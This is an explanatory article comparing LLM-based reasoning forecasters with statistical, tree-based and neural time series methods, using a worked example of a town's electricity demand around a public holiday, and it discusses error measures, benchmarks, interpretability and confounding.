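# Time series reasoning in large language models, and how it differs from pattern recognition in other forecasters

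## The forecasting task and its terms

A time series is a list of measurements of one or more quantities in order of time, such as a town's daily electricity use or a country's monthly inflation rate. Time series forecasting means predicting future values from past measurements. Grid operators, retailers and central banks use these forecasts to plan. Most of their methods, from statistical formulas to neural networks, find regularities in past numbers and extend them, which researchers commonly call pattern recognition. Since 2024, some researchers have instead asked large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to reason about past measurements, general knowledge and news of coming events to produce a forecast. A small example makes it easier to discuss how far the two approaches differ and whether the second forecasts any better.

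### Three weeks of electricity demand

Suppose a town's daily demand, in some convenient unit, runs as follows.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Week 2 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 62 | 52 |
| Week 3 (outcome) | 108 | 108 | 55 | 108 | 108 | 64 | 54 |

It is Sunday night at the end of week 2. The fourteen values so far are the history, the past values a forecaster can use. The seven days of week 3 are the horizon, the future steps it must predict. Wednesday of week 3 is a public holiday, and neither of the first two weeks had one.

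*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) defines classical forecasting as estimating $P(X_F \mid X_H)$, the joint distribution of the future values $X_F$ given the history $X_H$. A full forecast for week 3 would therefore give a probability for every possible sequence of values, including the chance that Monday and Tuesday are both high. Forecasters often provide less than this joint distribution. The textbook chapter *Choice under uncertainty* ranks the possible outputs from least to most sophisticated: a point forecast ("104 on Monday"), a prediction interval ("between 98 and 110, with 80% probability"), and a whole predictive distribution.

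The simplest sensible point forecast copies week 2. This seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last full cycle, is the usual baseline because it takes almost no computation and already captures the weekly pattern.

### Measuring the error

To compare forecasts across series of different sizes, researchers need an error measure without units. Percentage errors are the obvious candidate, but they divide by the actual value and so become infinite whenever that value is zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which instead divides the forecast's average error by the average error of a naive method on the history. Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *TFRBench*, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for forecasters that write out their reasons, use the seasonal version:

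$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n} |y_t - y_{t-m}|}$$

Here $y_t$ is the actual value at step $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast for that step, $n$ is the length of the history, $h$ is the length of the horizon, and $m$ is the length of one cycle. For the town, $n = 14$, $h = 7$ and $m = 7$.

The denominator of MASE is the average absolute difference between weeks 1 and 2. They differed by 4 on each of five weekdays and by 2 on each weekend day, for a total of 24. The numerator is the average absolute error of the forecast, which here copies week 2. This forecast misses by 4 on four weekdays, by 2 on each weekend day, and by 49 on the holiday, for a total of 69. Both are averages over seven days, so the sevens cancel and MASE is 69/24, or 2.88.

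If the forecaster treats the holiday as a Sunday and changes only Wednesday's forecast, to 52, the error on that day falls from 49 to 3, the total error falls to 23, and MASE is 23/24, or 0.96.

Better pattern recognition does not have the same effect. Demand grew by 4 on weekdays and by 2 at weekends, and a forecaster that extends this growth predicts six of the seven days exactly. It still does badly because it now predicts 108 for Wednesday, which is even further from the actual demand.

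| Forecast for week 3 | Value for Wednesday | Total error | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy week 2 | 104 | 69 | 2.88 |
| Extend the growth | 108 | 53 | 2.21 |
| Copy week 2, holiday as a Sunday | 52 | 23 | 0.96 |
| Extend the growth, holiday as a Sunday | 54 | 1 | 0.04 |

A MASE below 1 means that the forecast's average error is smaller than the naive method's average error on the history. It does not mean that the forecast beat the naive method on the horizon, which is why the seasonal naive forecast itself can score 2.88 here. Competitive methods can also score above 1. The textbook chapter *Error measures* cites some that scored 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data. That chapter uses a different naive method, which repeats the previous value instead of the previous cycle. Day-to-day changes in the town's history average 12, mostly because of the drop into each weekend and the jump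 out of it. With 12 as the denominator, the forecast that copies week 2 scores 0.82. The order of the four forecasts stays the same, but MASE figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers divide by the error of the same naive method.

MASE also requires a single forecast value for each day. A common measure for forecasts given as distributions is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It is the average distance between values drawn from the forecast distribution and the value that occurred, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from that distribution. Lower scores are better. If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, CRPS equals the absolute error.

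A forecaster who does not know whether Wednesday is a holiday might give even odds to demand of 104 and 52. If demand turns out to be 55, the CRPS is 26 − 13 = 13, which is better than the 49 for a single prediction of 104. On an ordinary Wednesday with demand of 108, the same hedge would have scored 17, which is worse than the 4 for the single prediction. CRPS is a proper scoring rule, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* as one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they issue the distribution they believe. Hedging is therefore right for a forecaster who is unsure about the holiday, while one who knows about it can predict 52 and score 3.

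### Two ways to supply the missing fact

Knowledge of the holiday can reach a forecaster as a number or as text.

A covariate is an additional numerical variable supplied alongside the series, such as temperature, price, or a holiday marker that equals 1 on holidays and 0 on other days. Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *WhatIf-Bench*, write the task with covariates as estimating $P(X_F \mid X_H, Z_H, Z_F)$, where $Z_H$ and $Z_F$ are the covariates' past and future values. A holiday marker fits this scheme well because its future values are known from the calendar. Covariates generally improve forecasts. *t0* (2026), the technical report on a forecasting model of that name, describes a test of the same trained model with and without covariates. Covariates raised its skill score by 6.3 points on tasks where their future values were known, and by 2.7 points where only past values were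 available.

The town's holiday is an awkward case, though, because the marker is 0 on all fourteen days of the history and first becomes 1 on the holiday itself. The history therefore contains no evidence of how a holiday affects demand. Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *CovNovBench*, use the term "policy onset" for the equivalent situation in medicine, where a treatment appears in the horizon but not in the history. They tested six models that accept covariates, using data on patients, simulated tumours and river flow. In 52 of 54 comparisons, error was higher when the future covariates went outside anything in the history than in ordinary cases. On the simulated tumours, policy onset multiplied error by roughly 24 to 57.

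Ashok and colleagues found a similar drop with simulated power grids, data centres, road traffic and water networks. They measured skill as the improvement over a forecast that repeats the last value. When the future covariates repeated a past event, every model scored between 48% and 85%. When the covariates took values beyond the historical range, the scores fell to between −7% and 50%. Unlike the town's history, the histories in these simulations contained other events from which a model could work out the direction of the effect.

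Neither study tested holidays, and a model trained on data with thousands of holiday markers may well make a decent guess at the dip. These fourteen numbers don't show how large the dip is, but two years of electricity data would include many marked holidays, and an ordinary numerical method could learn the size from those.

A forecaster can also be given context, which is information about the series supplied as text, such as a description, a rule or news of an event. Williams and colleagues add it to the definition as a further condition, $P(X_F \mid X_H, C)$, and count context as relevant only if it does not make forecasts worse on average. In one of their 71 hand-built tasks, the context is a warning that a cash machine will be inaccessible for some days, so withdrawals must be zero. In another, the context identifies the series as solar power production, so the values at night are zero.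 For the town, the context might be one sentence: "Wednesday is a public holiday, and most offices and factories will close." This sentence gives more information than the marker because it includes the reason demand might fall. But it contains no number, so a forecaster still has to turn "offices will close" into a value like 52.

### Foundation models, language models and reasoning traces

Until recently, researchers fitted a new model to each dataset. A time series foundation model is a neural forecaster trained once on a large and varied collection of series. It can then forecast a new series from its history without further training. Forecasting a dataset the model hasn't trained on is called "zero-shot" forecasting. In *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, Chen and Wang (2026) give scores for three such models on the 97 tasks of GIFT-Eval, a widely used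 benchmark, as of July 2026. The models' errors were between 0.485 and 0.516 on a scale where the seasonal naive forecast scores 1. The best of the listed statistical and neural baselines scored 0.816.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions. It can forecast because numbers can be written as text. The prompt lists fourteen values, and the model writes seven more. The prompt can also include covariates and the sentence about the holiday. On WhatIf-Bench, where the LLMs received all the numbers as text, the best LLM reached 72.5% skill overall, compared with 61% to 65% for the best foundation models.

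Many LLMs now write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. In Ahamed and colleagues' formulation of the forecasting task, a system first generates a trace $R$ from the history and a set of retrieved events, then derives the forecast from $R$ and the history. Under this formulation, news of an event can affect the forecast only through the trace. For the town, a trace might read: "Wednesday is a public holiday, workplaces close, demand should resemble a Sunday, last Sunday was 52." Only experiments can show whether a real model's forecast depends on its trace.

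### From the fact to the number

The better forecast for week 3 required a fact that was not in the numbers, and a way to estimate a number from that fact. Is making that estimate reasoning, and which forecasters can do it?

This step is arguably reasoning, because it combines a general rule (holidays close workplaces) with a particular observation (last Sunday's demand) to reach a value for a situation absent from the history. A sceptic could reply that "holidays look like Sundays" is also a pattern, but one found in other data. A foundation model could have learned it from thousands of other series, and an LLM from many sentences about holidays, so either might produce 52 without doing anything we would call inference. Whether the step counts as reasoning depends partly on what the word requires and partly on how each kind of forecaster gets from its inputs to its outputs.

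Forecasting papers of 2025 and 2026 often use the labels "fast thinking" and "slow thinking" to separate pattern recognition from reasoning. The terms come from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the contrast between quick, automatic judgement and slow, effortful judgement. AI researchers borrowed them for language models that write intermediate steps before answering. Wang, Cheng and Liu (2025) applied the contrast to forecasting in *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* They class any method that maps past values to future ones in a single pass as fast thinking, including most earlier uses of LLMs, and class models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as slow thinkers. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), from the same group at the University of Science and Technology of China, state in *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* that the logic of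 the fast methods is largely pattern recognition.

The labels describe procedure clearly enough, since anyone can check whether a system wrote intermediate steps, but they are a poor guide to which forecaster will handle the holiday correctly. A single-pass model might forecast 52 for Wednesday, while a model that wrote three pages about the town might still forecast 104.

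## How statistical, tree-based and neural forecasters recognise patterns

The definition of a regularity in past numbers varies by forecasting method. The town's data covers only fourteen days, so most of the methods can be worked through by hand.

### Exponential smoothing and ARIMA

Exponential smoothing keeps a running forecast and corrects it by a fraction of each new error. NIST's *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing*, a page in the US standards institute's handbook, gives a rule that amounts to

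$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\hat{y}_t = \hat{y}_t + \alpha\,(y_t - \hat{y}_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

In an example from Portland State University's *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*, the forecast is 128, the actual value is 133 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, so the next forecast rises by 0.3 × 5 to 129.5. Applying this rule repeatedly gives the value $k$ steps before the latest one a weight of $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$. The weights shrink exponentially with age, which gives the method its name.

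The rule has no term for the weekend, so after a low Sunday it predicts a low Monday. The Holt-Winters version adds a trend and a set of seasonal offsets, one for each day of the week. Minitab's *What are the level, trend, and seasonal components for Winters' method?*, a help page for a statistics package, lists the equations for the additive form:

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_t &= \alpha(y_t - s_{t-m}) + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1}) \\
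b_t &= \gamma(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}) + (1-\gamma)b_{t-1} \\
s_t &= \delta(y_t - \ell_t) + (1-\delta)s_{t-m} \\
\hat{y}_t &= \ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + s_{t-m}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\ell$ is the level, $b$ the trend and $s$ the seasonal offset, and $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ control how fast each one changes. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the trend stays at zero, the offsets stay at their week 1 values, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Demand averaged 87.1 in week 1, so the level starts there, and Monday's offset is +12.9. The forecast for Monday of week 2 is 87.1 + 12.9 = 100. The actual value is 104, so the new level is 0.5 × (104 − 12.9) + 0.5 × 87.1 = 89.1, and the forecast for Tuesday is 102. By Sunday night the level has reached 89.6, so the forecast is 102.5 for every weekday of week 3, including the holiday. The MASE is 3.03, slightly worse than copying week 2, because the level lags behind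 the growth and the trend, fixed at zero, can't correct for it.

ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, works on changes in the series. Nau's *Slides on ARIMA models* set out the usual procedure. The analyst subtracts earlier values from later ones until the series has no trend, looks at how strongly the result correlates with its own past, fits an equation, and checks whether any pattern remains in the errors. The equation is

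$$w_t = c + \phi_1 w_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p w_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q}$$

where $w_t$ is the series after $d$ rounds of differencing and $\varepsilon_t$ is the forecast error at step $t$. The three numbers $p$, $d$ and $q$ identify the model. A seasonal ARIMA can also subtract the value one full cycle earlier. For the town, that leaves week 2's changes from week 1: 4 on each weekday, 2 on Saturday and 2 on Sunday, with a mean of 3.43.

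Suppose the model has one autoregressive term, with $\phi_1 = 0.5$. Each day's predicted change is half as far from the mean as the previous day's change. Sunday's change was 2, which is 1.43 below the mean of 3.43. The predicted gaps are therefore 0.71 for Monday, 0.36 for Tuesday and 0.18 for Wednesday. Wednesday's predicted change is 3.43 − 0.18 = 3.25, and the forecast is 104 + 3.25 = 107.25. The forecast now includes the growth, which makes the holiday error larger.

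Exponential smoothing and ARIMA overlap. Simple exponential smoothing gives the same forecasts as an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, as the textbook chapter *ARIMA Models* notes. That model predicts $\hat{y}_{t+1} = y_t + \theta_1(y_t - \hat{y}_t)$, which becomes the smoothing rule when $\theta_1 = -(1-\alpha)$.

People supply knowledge to these methods mainly by choosing the model. They specify that the cycle is seven days long and decide whether to subtract once or twice. NIST's *Triple Exponential Smoothing* gives a multiplicative form in which weekend values are a percentage of the level instead of a fixed amount below it. That form suits the town's data a little better, since weekdays and Sundays both grew by 4%. An ARIMA model can also include a holiday marker as an extra term, but there is no way to estimate its coefficient from the town's history.

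Software can make some of these choices, given enough data. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) ran automatic versions of both methods on simulated series of different lengths. When a series had only two seasonal cycles of history, as the town's does, the automatic methods fell back to non-seasonal models. This led to the methods' largest failures in the study, even though the software had been given the correct cycle length.

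### Gradient-boosted trees

XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used packages for gradient-boosted trees, don't account for time order. They predict one column of a table from the others, so the analyst first has to turn the series into a table. Columns that hold earlier values of the series are called lag features. With a lag of seven days, the town's table starts in week 2, because there are no earlier values to fill the lag column for week 1.

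| Day | Demand 7 days earlier | Holiday marker | Demand (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon to Fri, week 2 (five rows) | 100 | 0 | 104 |
| Sat, week 2 | 60 | 0 | 62 |
| Sun, week 2 | 50 | 0 | 52 |
| Wed, week 3 | 104 | 1 | to be predicted |

A regression tree divides the rows by yes-or-no questions about the features. The algorithm tries every threshold between neighbouring values and keeps the split that most reduces the squared error. Here the first split separates rows where demand seven days earlier was above 80 from the rest, which cuts the sum of squared errors from 3,206 to 50. Another split, at 55, separates Saturday from Sunday. Each final group, called a leaf, predicts the average target of its training rows, giving predictions of 104, 62 and 52.

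Next Wednesday's lag value is 104, which is above 80, so the day falls in the weekday leaf and the prediction is 104. No leaf can predict more, because each leaf predicts an average of past targets and none of those exceeds 104. The lag has grown from 100 to 104, but every value above 80 leads to the same prediction.

Boosting, which adds many trees together, doesn't solve this. The algorithm starts from the mean target, 90.6, fits a tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output, and repeats. With a fraction of 0.1, the weekday prediction is 91.9 after one tree and 103.9 after fifty. No training row has a lag above 100 that could justify another threshold, so every tree puts next week's weekdays in the same leaf as last week's, and the prediction approaches 104 but doesn't exceed it. With several features, a boosted model can go somewhat beyond the training range when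 corrections from different trees add up in a new combination, but it still can't continue a trend.

Differencing avoids the ceiling. If the target is the change from the same day a week earlier, the weekday leaf holds +4, and Monday's forecast is 104 + 4 = 108. The forecast for the holiday is still 108, because the tree cannot split on the holiday marker until the training rows include a holiday.

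An analyst can also put knowledge about holidays into the features by replacing the day of the week with a "day type" that counts holidays as Sundays. A tree trained on raw demand then predicts 52 for Wednesday. A tree trained on weekly changes adds Sunday's change of +2 to last Wednesday's 104 and predicts 106, so the analyst must also change the base to last Sunday's 52. In both cases the analyst supplied the idea that a holiday resembles a Sunday, and it helps only if the rest of the table is consistent with it.

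### The M4 and M5 competitions

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has run public competitions since the 1980s, in which teams forecast the same series and the organisers score the forecasts against values the teams have not seen. M4, in 2018, used 100,000 series, mostly from business and economics, and supplied no covariates. Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won with a hybrid in which exponential smoothing modelled level and seasonality while a neural network learned from all the series at once. Its error was close to 10% lower than the benchmark's, which was an average of three smoothing methods. Twelve of the 17 most accurate entries combined mostly statistical methods, and all six pure machine-learning entries were less accurate than the benchmark.

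In the M5 competition in 2020, by contrast, tree-based models won. Teams forecast 28 days of unit sales at ten Walmart stores in three US states. The 42,840 series ranged from sales of single products in single stores to the total over all ten stores, and teams also had prices and a calendar of events. The winning entry averaged several LightGBM models, and its error was about 22% lower than that of the best statistical benchmark, again a form of exponential smoothing. Fewer than one team in ten beat that benchmark. Trees suited this data because thousands of related series gave them enough rows to learn from, and the prices and events gave them variables to split on. With its default settings, LightGBM would make no split on the town's seven rows, because it requires at least 20 rows in each leaf.

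### DLinear and PatchTST

In a neural forecaster, training adjusts a large set of weights until the network's outputs come close to what followed each stretch of past data. DLinear, which Ailing Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is about the simplest example. It takes a moving average of the history as the trend, subtracts it to get a remainder, multiplies each part by its own matrix of weights, and adds the results:

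$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_T\,\mathbf{T} + W_R\,(\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{T})$$

Each forecast is a weighted sum of past values. With 96 steps of history and 96 of horizon, the two matrices hold 18,432 weights. For the town, training could arrive at a weight of 2 on the value one week before the target day and −1 on the value two weeks before. Wednesday's forecast would then be 2 × 104 − 100 = 108, the same as extending the growth by hand. DLinear drew attention because it beat much larger transformer models on the standard benchmarks of the time. (A transformer is the type of network behind LLMs.)

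PatchTST, from Yuqi Nie and colleagues later that year, made transformers competitive again by changing their input. Earlier transformer forecasters treated each time step as a separate token, although a single hourly reading means little by itself. PatchTST instead divides the history into short, overlapping stretches called patches. With patches of 16 steps that start 8 steps apart, 512 past values become 64 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector and applies attention, which scores how relevant the patches are to one another and mixes their contents in proportion to the scores. A final linear layer turns the result into the forecast. Comparing 64 patches with each other requires 4,096 scores, compared with 262,144 for 512 single steps, which makes it practical to use a longer history.

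The standard version of PatchTST passes each series through the network separately, so neither temperature nor a holiday marker can affect the demand forecast, even if the dataset includes them. Knowledge enters the model almost entirely through the training data, along with a few settings such as patch length.

### Chronos-2 and TimesFM

The time series foundation models of the previous section use similar networks on a much larger scale. TimesFM-2.5, which Google released in September 2025, splits the history into patches of 32 steps and forecasts one patch at a time, feeding each predicted patch back in as history for the next. Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, note that errors accumulate in this process and that TimesFM-2.5 could use only the history of a single series. Amazon's Chronos-2, from October 2025, accepts groups of related series and covariates. Its attention layers alternate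 between comparing patches within a series across time and comparing the series in a group at the same point in time.

TimesFM-3, released on 31 August 2026, has the same kind of alternation. It predicts the whole horizon at once, and its developers trained it on more than a trillion time points. For a covariate with known future values, each token combines the current patch with the patches that follow, so information about a coming event can affect the forecast. In Jain and Sen's example, a shop's ice cream sales rise on promotion days. Given the promotion schedule, the model estimates the effect from past promotions and predicts an increase of about 20% on each planned promotion day. Without the schedule, it continues the weekly pattern and leaves out these increases. The town's series is a harder case because it contains no earlier holiday for the model to learn from, and its fourteen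 values fill less than half of one patch.

Rob Hyndman, one of the two statisticians who proposed MASE, doubts much of the published evidence that time series foundation models outperform statistical methods. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026), he complains that papers often compare the models against badly tuned versions of those methods. He also cites a count by Meyer and colleagues of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 foundation models. Only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. A model tested on data it was trained on may appear to generalise when it does not.

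Ebrahim and colleagues avoided this leak by generating 7,200 new series from nine known processes, including seasonal cycles, a sudden jump in level, growth that flattens out, and demand that is mostly zero. They forecast 12 steps ahead and compared each method's error with the lowest error for the same process and length of history. TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times the lowest, while every classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the lowest in at least one case. These high ratios came mostly from very short histories. Without those, automatic ARIMA's worst ratio was 1.62. When the data came from a seasonal ARIMA process and covered four or more cycles, automatic ARIMA was 21 to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3.

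The same study also tested TimesFM-3 on real data. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, it was level with the entries that finished fifth to seventh in 2018. On 101 macroeconomic series whose outcomes came after its documented training data, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the model and the classical methods. TimesFM-3's advantage seems to be reliability over short horizons when nobody has checked which formula fits, though an analyst who has the right formula and enough history can still do better.

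### Context parroting

Foundation models receive no formula for the series they forecast, but they can copy from its history. *Context Parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) builds on the observation that the first version of Chronos, when forecasting chaotic systems, often found a past stretch that resembled the latest values and copied what had followed it. Zhang and Gilpin turned this behaviour into an algorithm that needs no training.

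1. Take the last $D$ values of the history as the query.
2. Measure the distance between the query and every earlier stretch of $D$ values, leaving out those that end within the last $D$ steps.
3. Find the closest stretch and copy the values that came after it. If the copy reaches the end of the history before the forecast is long enough, repeat it.

For the town, with $D = 2$, the query is the last weekend, (62, 52). The closest earlier pair is the first weekend, (60, 50), at a distance of $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} = 2.8$. The next closest, (100, 60), is 38.8 away. Week 2 followed the first weekend, so the algorithm copies week 2 as its forecast. This matches the seasonal naive forecast, with its MASE of 2.88, but the algorithm doesn't need the length of the week as an input. It also forecasts 104 for Monday, when demand has grown to 108. Zhang and Gilpin acknowledge that the method assumes the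 statistics of the process stay the same over time.

Chaotic systems meet that assumption. They follow fixed equations, but small differences in their state grow exponentially, so they never quite repeat and have no fixed cycle to copy. Zhang and Gilpin simulated 135 of them, from fields including neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics, and had each forecaster predict the next 300 points from the past 512. Parroting had lower error than Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.0, Time-MoE, Moirai-2.0 and DynaMix, which was trained specifically on chaotic systems. Parroting also needed only about a millionth of the computation Chronos used.

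Parroting also did well on four other tasks, two with measured data and two with simulated data. Over 50 steps, its average error on electronic circuits was 0.083, compared with 0.111 for Chronos and 0.196 for TimesFM. On heart recordings, its error was 0.624, compared with 0.684 for Moirai, the best foundation model on that task. Moirai and Time-MoE were slightly more accurate than parroting on turbulence.

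The forecasts of several losing models soon flattened out towards the average. The researchers connect this with training models to minimise squared error. Such a model does best by predicting the average of the possible futures, which is a flat line if the system might be going up or down. Chronos instead sorts values into bins and learns the probability of each bin, as a language model does with words, and its forecasts kept the oscillations. It was the best of the transformers on the chaotic systems, and it beat parroting when the history was short. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that in such cases it can continue a local trend rather than only copy.

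The copying algorithm is simple enough to explain how accuracy grows with history. A longer history contains a closer match to the present, and a closer match stays close for longer. If $L$ is the length of the history and $d$ the fractal dimension of the system, which measures roughly how much space its states fill, the error one step ahead should shrink as

$$\text{error} \propto L^{-1/d}$$

For a two-dimensional system, four times as much history should halve the error. Across the simulated systems, the measured rates of improvement correlated with the predicted rates at about 0.85. Earlier researchers found that errors fell according to a similar power law when LLMs forecast dynamical systems from numbers written as text.

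The similarity may come from induction heads, circuits that transformers develop when trained on text and that continue repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Anna Kowalska" and the word "Anna" appears again, an induction head finds what followed the earlier "Anna" and raises the probability of "Kowalska". Parroting does the same with a stretch of several numbers, and accepts an approximate match. Zhang and Gilpin propose that circuits formed on language could therefore do useful forecasting with no further training, which would explain some of the early success of LLMs on plain numbers.

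The researchers inferred copying from similar behaviour, by comparing forecasts with those of a copying rule. They did not trace the circuits inside Chronos or any LLM. They also tested TimesFM-2.0 and the first Chronos, and the models that replaced those may rely less on copying. Their result does show that a lookup alone can produce a strong forecast.

### Which forecasters lead in 2026

On 7 September 2026, the top ten entries on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 tasks, were all agentic pipelines rather than single pretrained models (Sikder and Pillutla, 2026, *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*). These pipelines select or combine several forecasters for each series. "STRIDE w/ Synapse" ranked first. Nine of the ten entries declared no code that others could use to reproduce them.

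TimesFM-3 appears to be the most accurate of the publicly downloadable pretrained models. Jain and Sen report that it ranks first among them on GIFT-Eval and two other benchmarks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), which evaluates models on eight categories of series, found similar results in October. On GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks, TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in six of the eight categories. Its errors ranged from 0.506 to 0.698 of the seasonal naive forecast's, depending on the category, compared with 0.520 to 0.711 for Chronos-2.

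Differences this small are hard to interpret. GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks come from only 28 datasets, and results on tasks from the same dataset tend to be correlated. Sikder and Pillutla calculate that two entries must differ by about 6.8 places in average rank to be reliably distinguished, while the typical gap between neighbours in the top ten was 0.91. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 48 times as many datasets. The winner also depends on the scoring rule. The leading group had three entries when ranks were averaged, but about 17, including TimesFM-3, when errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast were averaged. A different pipeline came first under the second rule.

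How the evaluator runs a model can affect its error more than the choice of model does. When Sikder and Pillutla cut the available history to 512 steps, TimesFM-2.5's error rose by 15.3% on the 70 tasks with long enough series. The top ten models' errors on those tasks spanned only 11.8%. The leaderboard doesn't record how much history each model received.

### How much is left to predict

The differences may also be small because little predictable structure remains in the data. Researchers have tested neural forecasters for years on a handful of public datasets. One of the most popular is ETT, which records the temperature and load of electricity transformers. *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average improvement from new models on ETT fell from 15.0% in 2022 to 3.5% in 2025.

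They tried to estimate how low the error could go. For 940 series, they trained five neural models each, including DLinear and PatchTST, and kept the lowest error. They then measured how much each series varies in its patterns. The method cuts the series into windows of past and future values, computes the strength of each frequency in every window, and averages the squared distance of the windows from their mean. A series that repeats one cycle forever has a complexity $C$ of about zero. The best mean squared error (MSE) followed the curve

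$$\text{MSE} \approx e^{0.0053\,C} - 1$$

On the curve, a series with complexity 100 has an expected error of about 0.70, and one with complexity 200 about 1.89. For nearly all the variables in four standard datasets (ETT, Electricity, Weather and Exchange-Rate), the lowest error from existing models was below the curve. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that these datasets have likely reached their predictability limits. For many variables in Traffic, a dataset of road use, the lowest error was above the curve, perhaps because conditions on one road help to predict those on another and the models used one series at a time.

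"Limit" is too strong a word for what the method shows. The curve summarises what five existing models achieved, so an error below it means that current models do unusually well for a series of that complexity, but a new model might still do better. Complexity is also an imperfect guide, since its correlation with the logarithm of the error was 0.78, which leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained. Still, together with the shrinking improvements, the result is good reason to distrust a paper whose main evidence is a 1% gain on ETT. We would also learn little about two methods from a tie on ETT, since both may have extracted most of the information in the data.

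Any such limit applies only to forecasts made from past values alone. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasoning-Centric Time-Series Analysis*, cite the accuracy law when they argue that research should move towards causes and context. They note that a commonly used dataset of Australian electricity demand leaves out both weather and the calendar. Tests on such data can't show whether a forecaster could use news of a holiday.

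## What it means to call a forecaster a black box

A grid operator who sees a forecast of 108 for the town's holiday may want to know where the number came from. Researchers often call a forecaster a black box when it doesn't show this, but they use the term in three ways. Some mean that nobody can follow the computation. Others mean that the model doesn't explain a particular forecast, such as the 108 for Wednesday. Others mean that nothing in the model identifies what causes demand to rise or fall.

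Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if it is proprietary. Even an ARIMA equation with two coefficients would be a black box for as long as a software company kept it secret. Anyone can download models such as Chronos-2, so in forecasting the problem is mostly complexity.

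### How each kind of forecaster fares

An operator can fully break down the ARIMA forecast of 107.25 for the holiday into last Wednesday's demand, plus the average weekly change, minus a small correction. But the equation doesn't show what caused the change, since new houses, colder weather or a factory's extra shift could all produce the same average.

A single small decision tree is just as readable. For example, it might forecast 104 because demand seven days earlier was above 80. Boosting removes this readability by combining many trees. An ensemble of 500 trees with 31 leaves each has 15,500 leaves, and every forecast adds up the values of 500 of them. A person could check the sum but would learn little from it.

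DLinear falls in between. Its formula fits on one line, but with 96 steps of history each forecast value is a sum of 192 products. Deep networks such as PatchTST and the time series foundation models fail on all three counts unless they are modified with additions.

| Forecaster | Can a person follow the computation? | Is there an account of one forecast? | Is there a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, ARIMA | Yes | Yes, a few terms | No |
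| One small decision tree | Yes | Yes, the path to a leaf | No |
| Boosted ensemble | No | Only a sum of hundreds of leaves | No |
| DLinear | In principle | A long weighted sum | No |
| Deep network or foundation model | No | No | No |

Published labels don't match any one column of this table, so readers have to work out which complaint a writer has in mind. Zhou and colleagues credit XGBoost and LightGBM with "interpretability", while Rudin lists boosted trees with deep networks as complex models. Ahamed and colleagues call both statistical models and deep foundation models "black boxes", because they turn past data into numbers without giving any insight into the reasons. Their example is a model that correctly predicts a spike in electricity demand without identifying the weather event or holiday behind it. ARIMA is also a black box by that standard. *Interpretable mixture of experts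 for time series prediction* (2024) applies the term to deep models in general but exempts the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a deep network that computes a weight for each input variable.

### Associations and causes

Covariates don't necessarily supply the missing causes. In Jain and Sen's ice cream example, TimesFM-3 predicted about 20% more sales on promotion days. Suppose that a promotion itself adds 10 points and hot weather adds 20, that half of all promotion days are hot, and that no other days are. Promotion days then sell 20% more on average, and 20% is the right forecast as long as the shop keeps the same promotion schedule. If the owner moves the promotions to winter, they will add only 10%.

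*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) tested whether foundation models make this mistake. In its simulated series, a third variable affects both the outcome and a control, such as promotions, and raising the control by one unit adds 1 to the outcome. Bai ran each model twice, with a lower and a higher future path for the control, and took the difference between the forecasts as the model's estimate of the effect. Bai then repeated the test with histories in which the control varied independently of the third variable, as in an experiment. A model that had isolated the effect would give the same estimate with both kinds of history.

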